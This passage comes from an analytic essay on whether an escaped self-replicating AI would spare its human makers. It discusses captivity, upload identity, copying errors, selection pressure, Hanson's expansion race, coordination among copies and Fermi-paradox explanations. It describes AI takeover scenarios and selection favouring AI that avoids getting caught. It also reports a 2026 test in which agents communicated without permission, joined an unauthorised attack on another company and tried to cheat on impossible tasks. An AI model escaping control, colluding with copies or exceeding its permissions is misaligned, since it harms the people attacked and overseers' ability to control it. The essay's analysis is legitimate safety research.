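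Chickens suffer because farmers want something from them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to treat them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the point about chickens and still draw a darker conclusion, because an AI with no use for people would also have no practical reason to keep them. The essay accepts that a superintelligence would have to care about humanity at least slightly to keep people. It compares this with how people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't let die out if saving it were easy and completely safe.

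The comparison with animals is weakest here because a replicator may have nothing like the feelings that make people care about animals. Humans and other mammals inherited similar feelings from common ancestors, so people can usually recognise an animal's fear or pain. Pandas appeal to us partly because their round faces remind us of babies, which we evolved to look after. If a replicator learned from human writing, it might pick up some concern for the weak, but it would also have read about how people treat animals in factory farms.

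Unlike animals, people can explain what they want, so a keeper that cared about their wishes could find out how to treat them. But people, unlike bison, might also be able to build a rival to their keeper, and that could harm them by giving the keeper a reason to fear their escape.

### Whether an upload is the same person

If the replicator keeps only records of its makers, whether they have survived depends on what a person is. A genome is not the person it came from, since identical twins share one. A brain scan that nobody runs has no experiences, so at best it offers a chance of living again. It is much harder to say whether a running upload is the original person.

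Suppose a machine scans your brain, destroys it in the process and runs the result on a computer. The upload remembers your childhood, loves your children and insists that it is you. People who believe it usually say a person is a pattern of memory and character, and the material carrying the pattern doesn't matter. If surgeons replaced your brain cells one at a time with tiny devices that did the same job, there would be no obvious moment when you died, yet you would end up with a machine for a brain.

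The best-known objection starts from a machine that could scan your brain without harming it. Standing next to your upload, you would hardly agree to be shot because it was doing well. If the upload isn't you while you're alive, it is hard to see how your death could turn it into you. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compared such a copy to a twin brother who had branched off later than usual, and saw little value in it because they cared about whether their own experience would continue.

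The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that strict identity isn't what matters in survival. He thought you should care whether someone in the future will be connected to you in the right way through memory and character. On this view, uploading could be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the upload is strictly speaking someone else.

No experiment is likely to settle this, because the upload would say it had survived whether or not the person had. Greenblatt's rule, which makes the answer depend on the person's own consent, seems a sensible way to count deaths when people disagree about what death is. But it has the strange result that if the same machine scanned two sisters in the same way, one could survive and the other die because they held different views.

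### A kind master

Sparrow thinks that even if the makers survived and their keeper treated them well, the outcome would be disastrous, because they would be slaves. He relies on Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which holds that freedom means having no master. In Pettit's account, one party *dominates* another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master has the power to interfere.

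Governments have this kind of power too, but citizens can challenge their actions and eventually overthrow them. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks that an AI that always asked people what they wanted, or one that was certain never to want to harm them, would still dominate them if it could harm them whenever it chose. People would be free only if the AI were unable to act against them, and he doubts anyone could build a superintelligence with that limit. Fixing its motives might also leave it with a mistaken idea of what people want.

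Sparrow also expects this kind of dependence to change how people behave. Dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and people might try to please an AI so that it didn't turn against them. They would find it hard to plan their lives while wondering how it would react.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a more relaxed view. A superintelligence could set the conditions of life and still let people make their own choices, just as people obey the laws of physics in every detail without feeling that physics makes their decisions. But a keeper could change its rules whenever it liked, whereas nobody has to worry that the laws of physics will change.

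Sparrow's argument applies to sparing almost as much as to captivity. People whom the replicator left alone on Earth would still depend on it to go on doing so. By Pettit's standard they would be unfree too, unless it had made itself unable to change its mind, as Matolcsi's scheme requires. Sparing would still be better than captivity, because a person who may travel, marry and vote is better off than one in a cage, even if both depend on the replicator's will. Sparrow makes a good case that a kind keeper's captives would not be free, which is a reason not to build the keeper, but he doesn't show that they would be better off dead.

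### Captivity worse than death

Some captives might be treated badly. If a replicator had a use for people, it might keep them as badly as farmers keep chickens. It might also hurt them to put pressure on someone who cared about them. Greenblatt mentions such threats as one way a takeover could lead to something worse than death, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother with such a powerless group. If aliens or other AI systems were willing to trade for the makers' survival, the replicator would have a reason to keep the makers alive, but they would also be more valuable as hostages.

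Uploads would be in the most danger, because their keeper could prevent them from dying. One reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that pleading with AI systems to preserve humanity might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of great suffering. None of the arguments in the letter gave an AI a clear reason to make people's lives worth living. An AI that kept humans out of curiosity or as insurance could also do so without making anybody happy.

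### Whether permanent captivity is an existential catastrophe

Even comfortable captivity could be an existential catastrophe in the sense philosophers commonly use, which doesn't require anyone to die. Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes a world locked into a terrible form of society that it can't escape, and cases in which some small part of the potential remains.

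Permanent captivity would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, measured in resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If each has a hundred billion stars, a humanity confined to one star would have one part in 4×10²⁰ of what it might have had. The essay adds that people with so little matter could never grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge.

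The loss looks different if we count lives. A protected Earth that supported eight billion people for a billion years, each living to 80, would be home to about 10¹⁷ people, nearly a million times as many as have ever been born. Someone could reasonably call this a magnificent future and still accept that it was a tiny share of what was possible.

Both definitions also require the captivity to be permanent. A reserve that released its inhabitants after a thousand years would have delayed them for a long time, but they might recover most of what they had lost. However, they couldn't decide whether they would be released, or know in advance whether it would ever happen.

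Humanity would have hardly more resources on a free Earth than in a zoo, since the replicator would have taken the rest of the universe in both cases. People who care most about the distant future may therefore see little difference between sparing and containment, and not much more between either outcome and extinction. The difference is enormous for those who care most about the people alive when the replicator escapes.

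## Whether a motive to spare would survive copying and competition

A replicator that spares its makers has to keep doing so for as long as they are to survive. One AI system with a stable goal might manage this, but once it has copied itself, the makers' lives depend on a whole population. Some copies could lose the motive to spare them through copying errors or through changes the replicator makes to its own design. Those copies could then multiply faster, because they would not limit their growth to spare the makers. Slight kindness would be especially easy to lose, since a system that uses a trillionth of its resources on people would work just as well if it used none.

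### Copying errors

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how accurately a molecule must copy itself to preserve the information it carries. Take an original sequence of L digits, and let u be the chance that copying gets any one digit wrong. The chance of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − u)^L

Suppose the original leaves σ times as many copies as a faulty version does. If we ignore the rare errors that restore the original, it lasts only if σ · Q is greater than 1, which means that L must be less than about ln(σ) / u. Biologists call this limit the *error threshold*.

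If the original leaves twice as many copies as its mutants, and copying gets one digit in a thousand wrong, selection can preserve the original only up to a length of about 693 digits. At 500 digits, 61% of copies are perfect, and the original settles at about a fifth of the population. At 1,000 digits, only 37% are perfect, and because twice 0.37 is less than 1, errors build up faster than selection removes them and the original disappears.

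Even a replicator well within the limit could lose an instruction to leave people alone, because selection preserves only the digits that help with copying, and that instruction doesn't help. If a machine that loses the instruction copies itself just as well, σ is 1 and ln(σ) is zero, so no instruction is short enough to be safe. With an instruction of 1,000 digits and an error rate of one in a billion per digit, about one copy in a million would lose the instruction in each generation, and half the population would have lost it after 693,000 generations. An engineer could make this less likely by having the copying routine depend on the instruction, so that damage to one disables the other.

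A simpler remedy is to copy more accurately. Suppose a program has a trillion digits and copying gets one in a billion wrong, which makes a thousand errors per copy. If the machine stores three versions of every digit and uses the majority, a digit comes out wrong only when at least two versions are wrong. The chance of that is about 3×10⁻¹⁸, so only about one copy of the program in 330,000 would contain an error. With five versions, about one copy in 100 trillion would. With fifteen, even a single faulty copy would be unlikely, even if all the stars in ten billion galaxies were turned into one-kilogram machines.

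Designers can therefore make copying errors about as rare as they like by using some extra memory. The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which they wouldn't if one broken component damaged them all. Every copy would also inherit any mistake in the original program.

### Worn parts and new designs

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016), who works on ageing, thought that self-copying space probes would eventually fail even if their software never changed, because slightly inaccurate tools would build still less accurate ones. He was applying the chemist Leslie Orgel's 1963 suggestion that errors in a cell's protein-making machinery could cause it to build still worse machinery, until the cell failed.

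In his illustrative model, each copy loses 5% of its parent's quality, so a probe of generation n works at a fraction S = 0.95ⁿ of full quality. It needs 425 / (S − 0.1) years to build the next one, which starts at 500 years and rises as quality falls. By the 45th generation quality is below 10%, and copying stops. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years.

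A limit of 45 generations could save the makers from a tiny replicator but not from a large one. If each machine built two copies and then wore out, the 45th generation would contain about 35 trillion machines. At the smallest size Freitas considered workable for a nanomachine, they would weigh 60 milligrams altogether. If each machine were a one-tonne factory, they would weigh about seven times as much as all living things, provided they found the material.

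Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe without this weakness, just as living cells keep their errors at a stable level. He argues that engineers wouldn't bother, because extra precision slows copying and people with finite lives want results soon. This is a reasonable guess about a probe that does what its makers want, but a runaway AI system would have its own reasons to keep its descendants working. It could check each new part against the blueprint so that the parent's faults didn't accumulate.

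Error correction compares a copy with the original, so it can't help when the replicator changes the copy on purpose. A replicator that wants to improve will design successors, and it could misjudge any new design and lose the motive to spare. It would usually try to pass on its goals, but its makers had already failed to pass on theirs. If each redesign had a 1% chance of permanently losing the motive, the motive would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. A replicator could avoid this risk by never changing its design, but it might then fall behind others that kept improving.

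### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson developed the best-known model of what competition would do to replicators that spread through space. In his model, "seeds" land at stars, grow into colonies and send out more seeds. Colonists' values vary or can change, each colony acts for itself, and nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so whoever lands first keeps the star.

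If two seeds from each colony at the front of this expansion survive on average to found new colonies, a colony could trade some of that growth for speed, perhaps by launching fewer seeds that fly faster. Its descendants would still increase in number, and they would pull ahead to become the new front. This would continue until only one seed per colony survived on average, leaving no spare growth to trade for speed. Any colony that had kept resources back for another purpose would have fallen behind. Hanson writes in *The Great Filter* that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

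But the makers live where the expansion began. In 1998 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders and leave the interior fairly untouched. In a mailing-list reply, Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would have to model it. In his own model, few colonists stay behind, and they leave large amounts of resources unused. Makers who survived the early stages might therefore find the replicators gone. But Hanson also found cases in which selection favours colonists who don't leave a star until growth there has slowed. Such colonists would do much of their growing on and around the makers' planet.

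Hanson's argument also requires many generations. *Space races*, a reply to it, points out that his colonists settle a short distance at a time, which gives selection many chances to act. Colonists who launched directly at very distant targets would need few generations, so the first generation's values might largely survive.

Some values could survive even a long race to expand, because acting on them can be postponed. For example, a lineage that wanted to fill the universe with music could expand as fast as any rival for a million years and compose afterwards. But it couldn't postpone sparing its makers, because they would be dead by then, and at most it could store their brain scans and keep expanding.

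### Selection among AI systems

Competition could begin long before any replicator leaves Earth. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will shape AI systems whether or not anyone intends it. Selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Companies already adapt AI systems to different tasks, build new ones from old ones, and imitate the most successful.

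Hendrycks imagines some firms telling their AI systems not to break the law, while less scrupulous firms tell theirs not to get caught. A system that only has to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding one can, as well as some profitable things that are illegal. Firms that use it will tend to win and others will copy them, so dishonest AI can become common even if no one wants it.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, even counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish systems, but it also makes that conclusion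 less alarming, because a system could be selfish in this sense without ever killing anyone.

For now, people also do much of the selecting, and they can reject systems that behave badly. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could overcome the competitive pressure, though he doesn't expect it by default. Once a replicator had run away, people would no longer do the selecting. How soon selection removed the motive to spare them would then depend on how much that motive slowed a lineage's growth.

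### Two lineages

Consider two lineages of self-copying machines that differ only in that one spares the makers. The ruthless lineage doubles in every period T. Sparing cuts the other lineage's growth rate by a fraction c. If they start with R₀ ruthless machines and S₀ sparing ones, then after a time t

R(t) = R₀ · 2^(t/T)

S(t) = S₀ · 2^((1 − c)t/T)

Dividing gives the number of sparing machines for each ruthless one:

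S(t) / R(t) = (S₀ / R₀) · 2^(−ct/T)

Here t/T is the number of times the ruthless lineage has doubled. The ratio halves every 1/c doublings, because c · t/T rises by 1 in that time.

The supply of matter limits how many times a replicator can double. A one-kilogram machine would need about 170 doublings to turn all the stars in ten billion galaxies into copies of itself. The results below assume that the lineages start out equal.

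| Growth rate lost by sparing | Doublings needed to halve the ratio | Sparing machines per million ruthless ones after 170 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | about 8 |
| 1% | 100 | about 308,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 889,000 |
| One part in a billion | 1 billion | 999,999.9 |

A replicator that already collected most of the Sun's output would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight, so the bottom row is about right for that case. Selection would have almost no effect while the machines were multiplying, but it could matter later if machines wore out and others replaced them. If ruthless machines left one part in a billion more successors each year, the ratio of sparing to ruthless machines would halve in about 700 million years.

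A delay works differently. Suppose the sparing lineage grows just as fast but starts a time d later, because it has to move people to safety. Then

S(t) / R(t) = (S₀ / R₀) · 2^(−d/T)

The ratio between the two lineages does not depend on the time t, so the sparing lineage falls behind once and then keeps its share. If the delay d is a month and the machines double once a year, the sparing lineage ends up with 94% as many machines as its rival. If they double once a month, it has half as many, and if they double daily, it has about a billionth as many.

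Even that assumes latecomers will find something left. Suppose both lineages set out from the same solar system at speed v for a star at distance D, and the first to arrive keeps it. If sparing the creators delays departure by d, the ruthless probes arrive after D/v and the sparing ones after D/v + d. The sparing lineage arrives second however far away the star is, so it wins nothing anywhere. Christiano estimates that a month's delay would lose a lone replicator about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, but in this race it would lose the sparing lineage all of it.

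The loss is much smaller if the lineages start from different stars. If their homes are a distance L apart, then on the line between them the sparing lineage reaches a point x away from its home at the same moment as its rival when

x/v + d = (L − x)/v

so x = (L − vd)/2. Without the delay, x would be L/2. The sparing lineage has lost half the distance its rival travels in a month, which is at most about a hundredth of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. It might also make up lost time. On a voyage of 2,000 years, flying 0.004% faster would recover the month, unless its rivals were already flying as fast as they could, as in Hanson's model.

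The survival of the sparing lineage wouldn't be enough to protect the makers. If half the machines in the solar system leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and the other half don't, the ruthless half will fill the gap unless the sparing machines defend it. Fighting off equals could use far more than a billionth of their resources. So the makers' survival depends heavily on whether ruthless copies appear and whether the others can stop them while they are still few.

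### Whether copies could coordinate

Replicators that can think might foresee all this. If every copy wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, no copy cares which of them makes the paperclips. They have no reason to race one another, and good reason to destroy a mutant that wants something else. This would not be true if each copy cared mainly about its own survival.

Such policing usually works in the human body, but it can fail. The body's cells descend from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes, and most stop dividing when the body needs them to. Cells that lose this restraint can grow into a cancer. The body destroys or contains most of them for decades, yet about one person in five develops cancer at some point.

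Systems with different goals might bargain instead. They could show each other their code, agree on limits, or jointly build a successor with compromise goals and hand power to it. But each would need proof that the other was actually running the code it had shown and had no machines hidden elsewhere. Distance would make enforcement harder. Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce claims to empty stars, partly because seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light would be so hard to police.

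A single system that dominated all the others could enforce any rules it chose. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) wrote that only unified control over the universe could replace evolution in the long run. Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period, and observed that living things have so far coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe. Advanced AI systems may coordinate much better. It would be odd for something far more intelligent than people to keep using up resources in a competition that every competitor would prefer to end.

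AI systems might learn to coordinate only after many generations had built their successors, and by then selection could have removed any concern for people. Coordination would preserve whatever goals the systems had when they reached their agreement. Replicators that were all indifferent to their makers could cooperate perfectly with one another and still kill their makers.

### Whether powerful agents usually make peace

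Some people expect a peaceful outcome even without formal agreements, because powerful agents with different goals usually seem to reach one. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, and the wolves hunt rodents rather than the young monkeys. People protect bees, swim away from jellyfish and pay no attention to most plankton. Wiping out an opponent also tends to get harder as the survivors hide or fight back. On this view, greater power would give an AI system as many new ways to cooperate with people or avoid them as to destroy them, so there is no reason to expect it to choose destruction more often.

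This evidence is misleading because it includes so many species that have nothing humans want. If 9,900 of 10,000 species never compete with people for anything, and people wipe out 80 of the other 100, then 99.2% of the relationships have still turned out peacefully. But a species living on good farmland is one of those 100, so its chance of extinction is 80%.

We should therefore look at cases where a much more powerful newcomer wanted the same land, or the animals themselves. Most kinds of large land animals in Australia and the Americas died out in the millennia after people arrived, though scientists still argue about how much a changing climate contributed. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people, lost far fewer. This suggests that peace is less likely when the more powerful side arrives quickly, before the weaker side has had a chance to adapt.

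The number of peaceful options is also a poor guide to how likely an agent is to choose one. An AI system with a thousand ways to avoid people might still find that killing them would use fewer resources. And powerful agents can keep the peace among themselves by harming someone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided fighting one another over Poland by dividing it between them, and in 1795 it ceased to exist as a state.

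### What a population of AI agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test with tens of thousands of similar AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated without permission and that about 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on another company. Of the 533 agents that were active in the group before the attack, over 90% joined the attack.

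About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, so their decisions were far from independent. This is a reason not to rely on some copies to restrain the rest. If one copy will abandon a rule under certain conditions, the others may well do the same under those conditions. METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is modest evidence that copies could coordinate, although here they coordinated against the rules.

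The incident is much weaker evidence about whether restraint survives copying. The agents didn't produce descendants that inherited their behaviour, so selection could not act across generations. Those that made contact were also unusual, since many had unknowingly received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it considered unreliable.

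Researchers could test the question more directly by putting AI agents in a sealed simulation where they gather resources and build successors, and giving them all a rule to leave one reserve alone. Some groups would make exact copies and others would redesign their successors. The researchers could vary how much growth the agents lost by obeying the rule, whether the first to reach a resource kept it, and whether agents could inspect and punish one another. In additional groups, half the agents would start without the rule.

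If obeying the rule slowed growth by 1% and only selection were at work, the ratio of obedient agents to the others in those mixed groups should halve about every 100 doublings. A much faster fall would suggest that agents were abandoning the rule through redesign or imitation, and a slower one that they were enforcing it on each other. Seeing the rule disappear would be more informative than seeing it last, because agents might behave better when they suspected someone was watching.

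## What the absence of visible replicators in space tells us

If civilisations around other stars have built self-copying machines, those machines may have been copying and competing for millions of years, far longer than any experiment on Earth could run. Astronomers have found no sign of them. Some writers conclude that nobody else exists, and others that sensible civilisations don't build such machines. But the absence of visible replicators is very weak evidence about what replicators do to their makers.

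### Why one fleet would be enough

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart pointed out that ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the Galaxy in about 650,000 years, or two million at most, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so earlier civilisations have had plenty of time to get here.

Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing Hart's colonists with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel to other stars and copy themselves there. In a passage that Centauri Dreams (2026) quotes, he wrote that the makers need to build only enough probes for one to copy itself at another star. Later generations would use local materials and cost the makers nothing. Tipler thought the probes could fill the Galaxy within 300 million years, even with the rockets of his day. *Cosmological thinking* (2010)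 gives his estimate as about 200 million years at a tenth of the speed of light. Both times are less than a tenth of the Earth's age.

Distance limits the spread of the probes more than their numbers do, as with Freitas's airborne nanomachines. After only 37 doublings, a single probe's descendants would outnumber 100 billion stars, but they would still have to reach those stars.

Tipler concluded that no other intelligent beings exist, since one civilisation with one successful probe would have been enough. His argument relies on what the astrophysicist David Brin called the principle of non-exclusiveness, the idea that aliens won't all behave alike. An explanation of the silence therefore has to cover every civilisation that could have sent probes.

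*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to other galaxies. Its model has only three parameters: how often a wave of probes starts, how fast it travels, and when the first one could have started. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies would be enough to have filled half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. The model doesn't cover whether anyone can build a machine that survives such a journey and still copies itself at the other end, which remains unknown.

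### Whether anyone would build them

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that such probes would endanger their makers and everyone else, so prudent civilisations wouldn't build them. According to *Cosmological thinking*, they calculated that unrestrained copying could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within two million years. Centauri Dreams notes that they assumed much faster copying than Tipler had.

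The explanation that civilisations choose not to build replicators requires nearly all of them to be prudent. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilisations are rarely united, and that a few individuals might eventually be able to defy a ban and build probes. Suppose the Galaxy has had 10,000 civilisations, and each has a 99.9% chance of never launching a probe. If their choices are independent, the chance that none launches a probe is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If each has a 99.99% chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them abstain is 37%. Restraint could still explain the absence of visible probes if civilisations don't choose independently, for instance because an early one prevents all the others from building them.

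Even if Sagan and Newman were right that civilisations choose not to build replicating probes, the absence of visible probes could at most show that potential makers feared them, not that probes destroy their makers. A civilisation that wrongly believed the probes were deadly would hold back just as one with good evidence would.

Tipler had already answered the worry about dangerous mutations by proposing the same kind of self-checking that could keep nanomachines from evolving. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) defends this answer by comparing mutations in probes to cancer. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, roughly one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never develop cancer, and Wiley expects engineers to do better than evolution.

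This comparison assumes that building a spacecraft is no more error-prone than dividing a cell, and it covers only accidental changes. Wiley thinks a highly intelligent probe would recognise a harmful descendant, but if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, such a probe could have harmful aims itself and pass them on to its descendants without error.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls the fear of probes consuming the Galaxy "unwarranted". He points out that species go extinct, so replication can end, but bacteria have kept copying themselves for over three billion years. He also recommends error correction, careful calibration of tools (which would answer Kowald's argument about worn machinery), and a limit on the number of generations, like the one that stops most human cells after roughly 50 divisions.

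If each generation travelled five light years, a limit of 50 generations would stop the probes within 250 light years of home, about as far as Kowald's worn-out probes get. To cross the Galaxy within that limit, each generation would have to travel about 2,000 light years. But probes with a working limit, like nanomachines with a working counter, are not runaway replicators.

### Whether probes would eat one another

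Perhaps someone launched probes, but something reduced their numbers. In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes might mutate into predators that used other probes as raw material, since a ready-made machine is a richer source of parts than an asteroid.

Forgan tested this by simulating 500 stars in the part of the Galaxy most suitable for life. He joined the stars into a network and let predators and prey travel along its links. At each star he used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Without the travel terms, they are

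dR/dt = b · R · (1 − R/K) − d · R · P

dP/dt = e · R · P − m · P

R is the number of prey probes at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands. The prey population grows at rate b towards a carrying capacity K, and d measures how quickly predators destroy prey. Predators multiply by consuming prey, at a rate set by e, and break down at rate m.

In Forgan's basic run, b is 0.6, d is 1.333, e and m are both 1, and K is 20. The second equation balances when R = m/e = 1, and the first then gives P ≈ 0.43. Each star therefore ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, compared with 20,000 prey if there were no predators. Predators reduce the prey population by 95%, but half a million prey remain across the network.

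Forgan also cut the rate of travel between stars by a factor of a million. The populations then took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but reached similar totals. When he varied the growth rates or carrying capacities from star to star, the numbers kept fluctuating, but many prey always survived. He concluded that predation was "in effect not a solution at all".

His rates are guesses, since nobody has observed such a population. If predators broke down a thousand times more slowly, the equations would give only about one prey probe per star. But they would also give about 450 predators per star, and it would be just as hard to explain why astronomers don't see those.

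Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think Forgan's model treats predator probes too much like foxes, which starve without rabbits. A mutant probe that has begun to consume its relatives can probably still mine asteroids. When they add this to the model, the mutants drive the original probes extinct and keep spreading. In their main example, the original probes would have grown at a rate of about 1 without any mutants, and the mutants grow at 0.75 once they have the resources to themselves. The population therefore doubles every 0.92 units of time instead of every 0.69, a slowdown that hardly explains why we see no probes.

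In this model, a probe becomes a predator when it stops recognising its relatives as "self". A rule for recognising and protecting the makers could fail similarly. But neither model includes the makers, so the simulations don't show how often such a rule would fail or what would follow.

### Whether anything could hold back the front

Wiley gives a geometrical reason to doubt that predators could contain a fleet. The probes spread outwards from home in all directions. If a predator appears on the eastern edge and its descendants travel at the same speed as the probes, they cannot catch those heading west until those probes reach the edge of the Galaxy. At most, the predators can keep the fleet out of the region behind them, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". Predators that arose in enough places around the home star could enclose the fleet, but fleets from other civilisations might fill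 the space it could not reach.

The equal speeds matter a great deal, because predators that arose 100 light years from home and spread 10% faster would overtake the whole fleet by the time it was 2,100 light years from home. But in Hanson's race the probes at the front are travelling as fast as they can, so predators that stop to feed may struggle to keep up.

Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that expansion could stall because some colonies would lose interest in it. In his model, each new colony has a one in three chance of being the kind that expands, and colonies that don't expand eventually surround those that do. Wiley reran the model with two changes. Colonies sometimes die, which opens gaps for others to expand through, and colonies that have stopped expanding can start again. Even if the chance of a colony starting again is very small, the expansion eventually reaches everywhere.

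Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, argues that probes, like species, face successive threats, and that the number of survivors falls as an inverse power of the number of threats. This might eliminate most of them but not all, and Tipler's argument requires only one surviving fleet. If the number of survivors fell as the inverse square of the number of threats, 100 out of 10,000 fleets would survive ten threats.

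Probes might also have spread without our noticing. Freitas argued in 1983 that the lack of visible probes rules out only conspicuous, cancer-like expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly proposes that machines could expand in ways that are hard to observe. A fleet that used a few asteroids in each system and then stopped would be consistent with everything astronomers have seen.

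### Berserkers, zoos and planetariums

If some explanations of the silence are true, we are in danger or in captivity. One is that machines destroy civilisations as they appear. Writers call these machines *berserkers*, after Fred Saberhagen's science-fiction stories, in which weapons from an ancient war kill everyone they can, including their builders. Ellery notes that striking first is the best strategy in a simple game-theory model where two civilisations meet only once and know nothing about each other. Copying errors could also turn harmless exploring machines into berserkers.

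Our survival is good evidence against some berserkers but not others. Oxygen has marked the Earth as a probable home of life for about two billion years, so machines that attacked any living planet should have come long ago. Machines that waited for radio signals would have had only about a century to respond. For each light year of distance, our first broadcast takes one year to reach them, and the trip here takes ten years at a tenth of the speed of light, so only those within about nine light years could have arrived by now. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so if berserkers were stationed at every star and could detect our early signals, some would probably have arrived about 46 years after the first broadcast.

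A reader of Centauri Dreams imagined a civilisation that releases carefully limited machines to hunt down self-copying probes and whoever made them. The machines would leave us alone until we built a replicator, but might then kill us even if our replicator was harmless to us.

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the *zoo hypothesis*, that advanced civilisations have set our region aside and deliberately avoid contact with us, and that we will never find them because they don't want us to. A runaway replicator could run such a zoo as well as a civilisation could, and might do so for any of the reasons for containment already described. But Brin's principle applies here too, because a single careless visitor would reveal the zoo to us. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible if one power controls the whole region.

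Stephen Baxter went further in 2001 with the *planetarium hypothesis*, in which the empty sky is a simulation. He estimated that a civilisation with the energy of an entire galaxy could perfectly simulate our present surroundings, but not those of a human culture spread across 100 light years, so people could in principle test the hypothesis by travelling far enough. However, if the sky is fake, so is most of our evidence that the Galaxy is old and full of stars, and without that evidence the silence needs no explanation.

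### How well each hypothesis fits

A hypothesis gains support when it makes what we observe more likely than its rivals do. Here the observations are that we see no replicators in space and that we are alive.

| Hypothesis | Does it predict a quiet sky? | Does it predict living observers on Earth? | What became of the replicators' makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has launched a replicator that spreads far | Strongly | Strongly | Unknown, if there were any |
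| Replicators spread but take little | Fairly strongly | Fairly strongly | Could be either alive or dead |
| Replicators consume everything, spreading slowly | Weakly | Only where none has arrived | Probably dead |
| Replicators consume everything, spreading at nearly the speed of light | Fairly strongly, for anyone still alive | Only where none has arrived | Probably dead |
| Berserkers | Strongly | Weakly if they attack all life, better if they wait for radio | Could be either alive or dead |
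| Police that destroy replicators and their makers | Strongly | Strongly, until we build one | Dead, except perhaps those who made the police |
| Zoo | Strongly | Strongly | Could be either alive or dead |
| Planetarium | Strongly | Strongly, though we may be simulated | Could be either alive or dead |

Ball and Baxter designed the zoo and planetarium hypotheses to fit a quiet sky. The quiet sky is evidence against conspicuous replicators, but it doesn't help us decide whether nobody has launched a far-spreading replicator or we live in a zoo. Suppose someone begins by thinking the first is 50 times as likely as the second. If both hypotheses predict a quiet sky with certainty, the first will still be 50 times as likely after they have looked.

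### Nobody observes from a consumed planet

The fourth row of the table shows a problem with using our survival as evidence. If replicators had consumed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so every observer finds that their planet has escaped, whether most planets escape or hardly any do. This is an *observer selection effect*, and its strength depends on how fast the replicators travel.

Suppose a wave of probes set out a time T ago at speed v, consuming everything it reached. Light from its starting point has travelled a distance cT, where c is the speed of light, and the probes have travelled vT. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the probes have already consumed this share of the places from which someone could have seen them:

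(vT)³ / (cT)³ = (v/c)³

| Speed of the wave | Share of viewing places already consumed |
|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 97% |

Almost everyone who could see a slow wave of replicators is still alive to see it, so our failure to see one is good evidence that there are none nearby. A very fast wave follows close behind its own light and has already killed nearly everyone that light has reached. The survivors mostly live where the light hasn't arrived and see no sign of the wave, so our quiet sky is weaker evidence against a fast wave.

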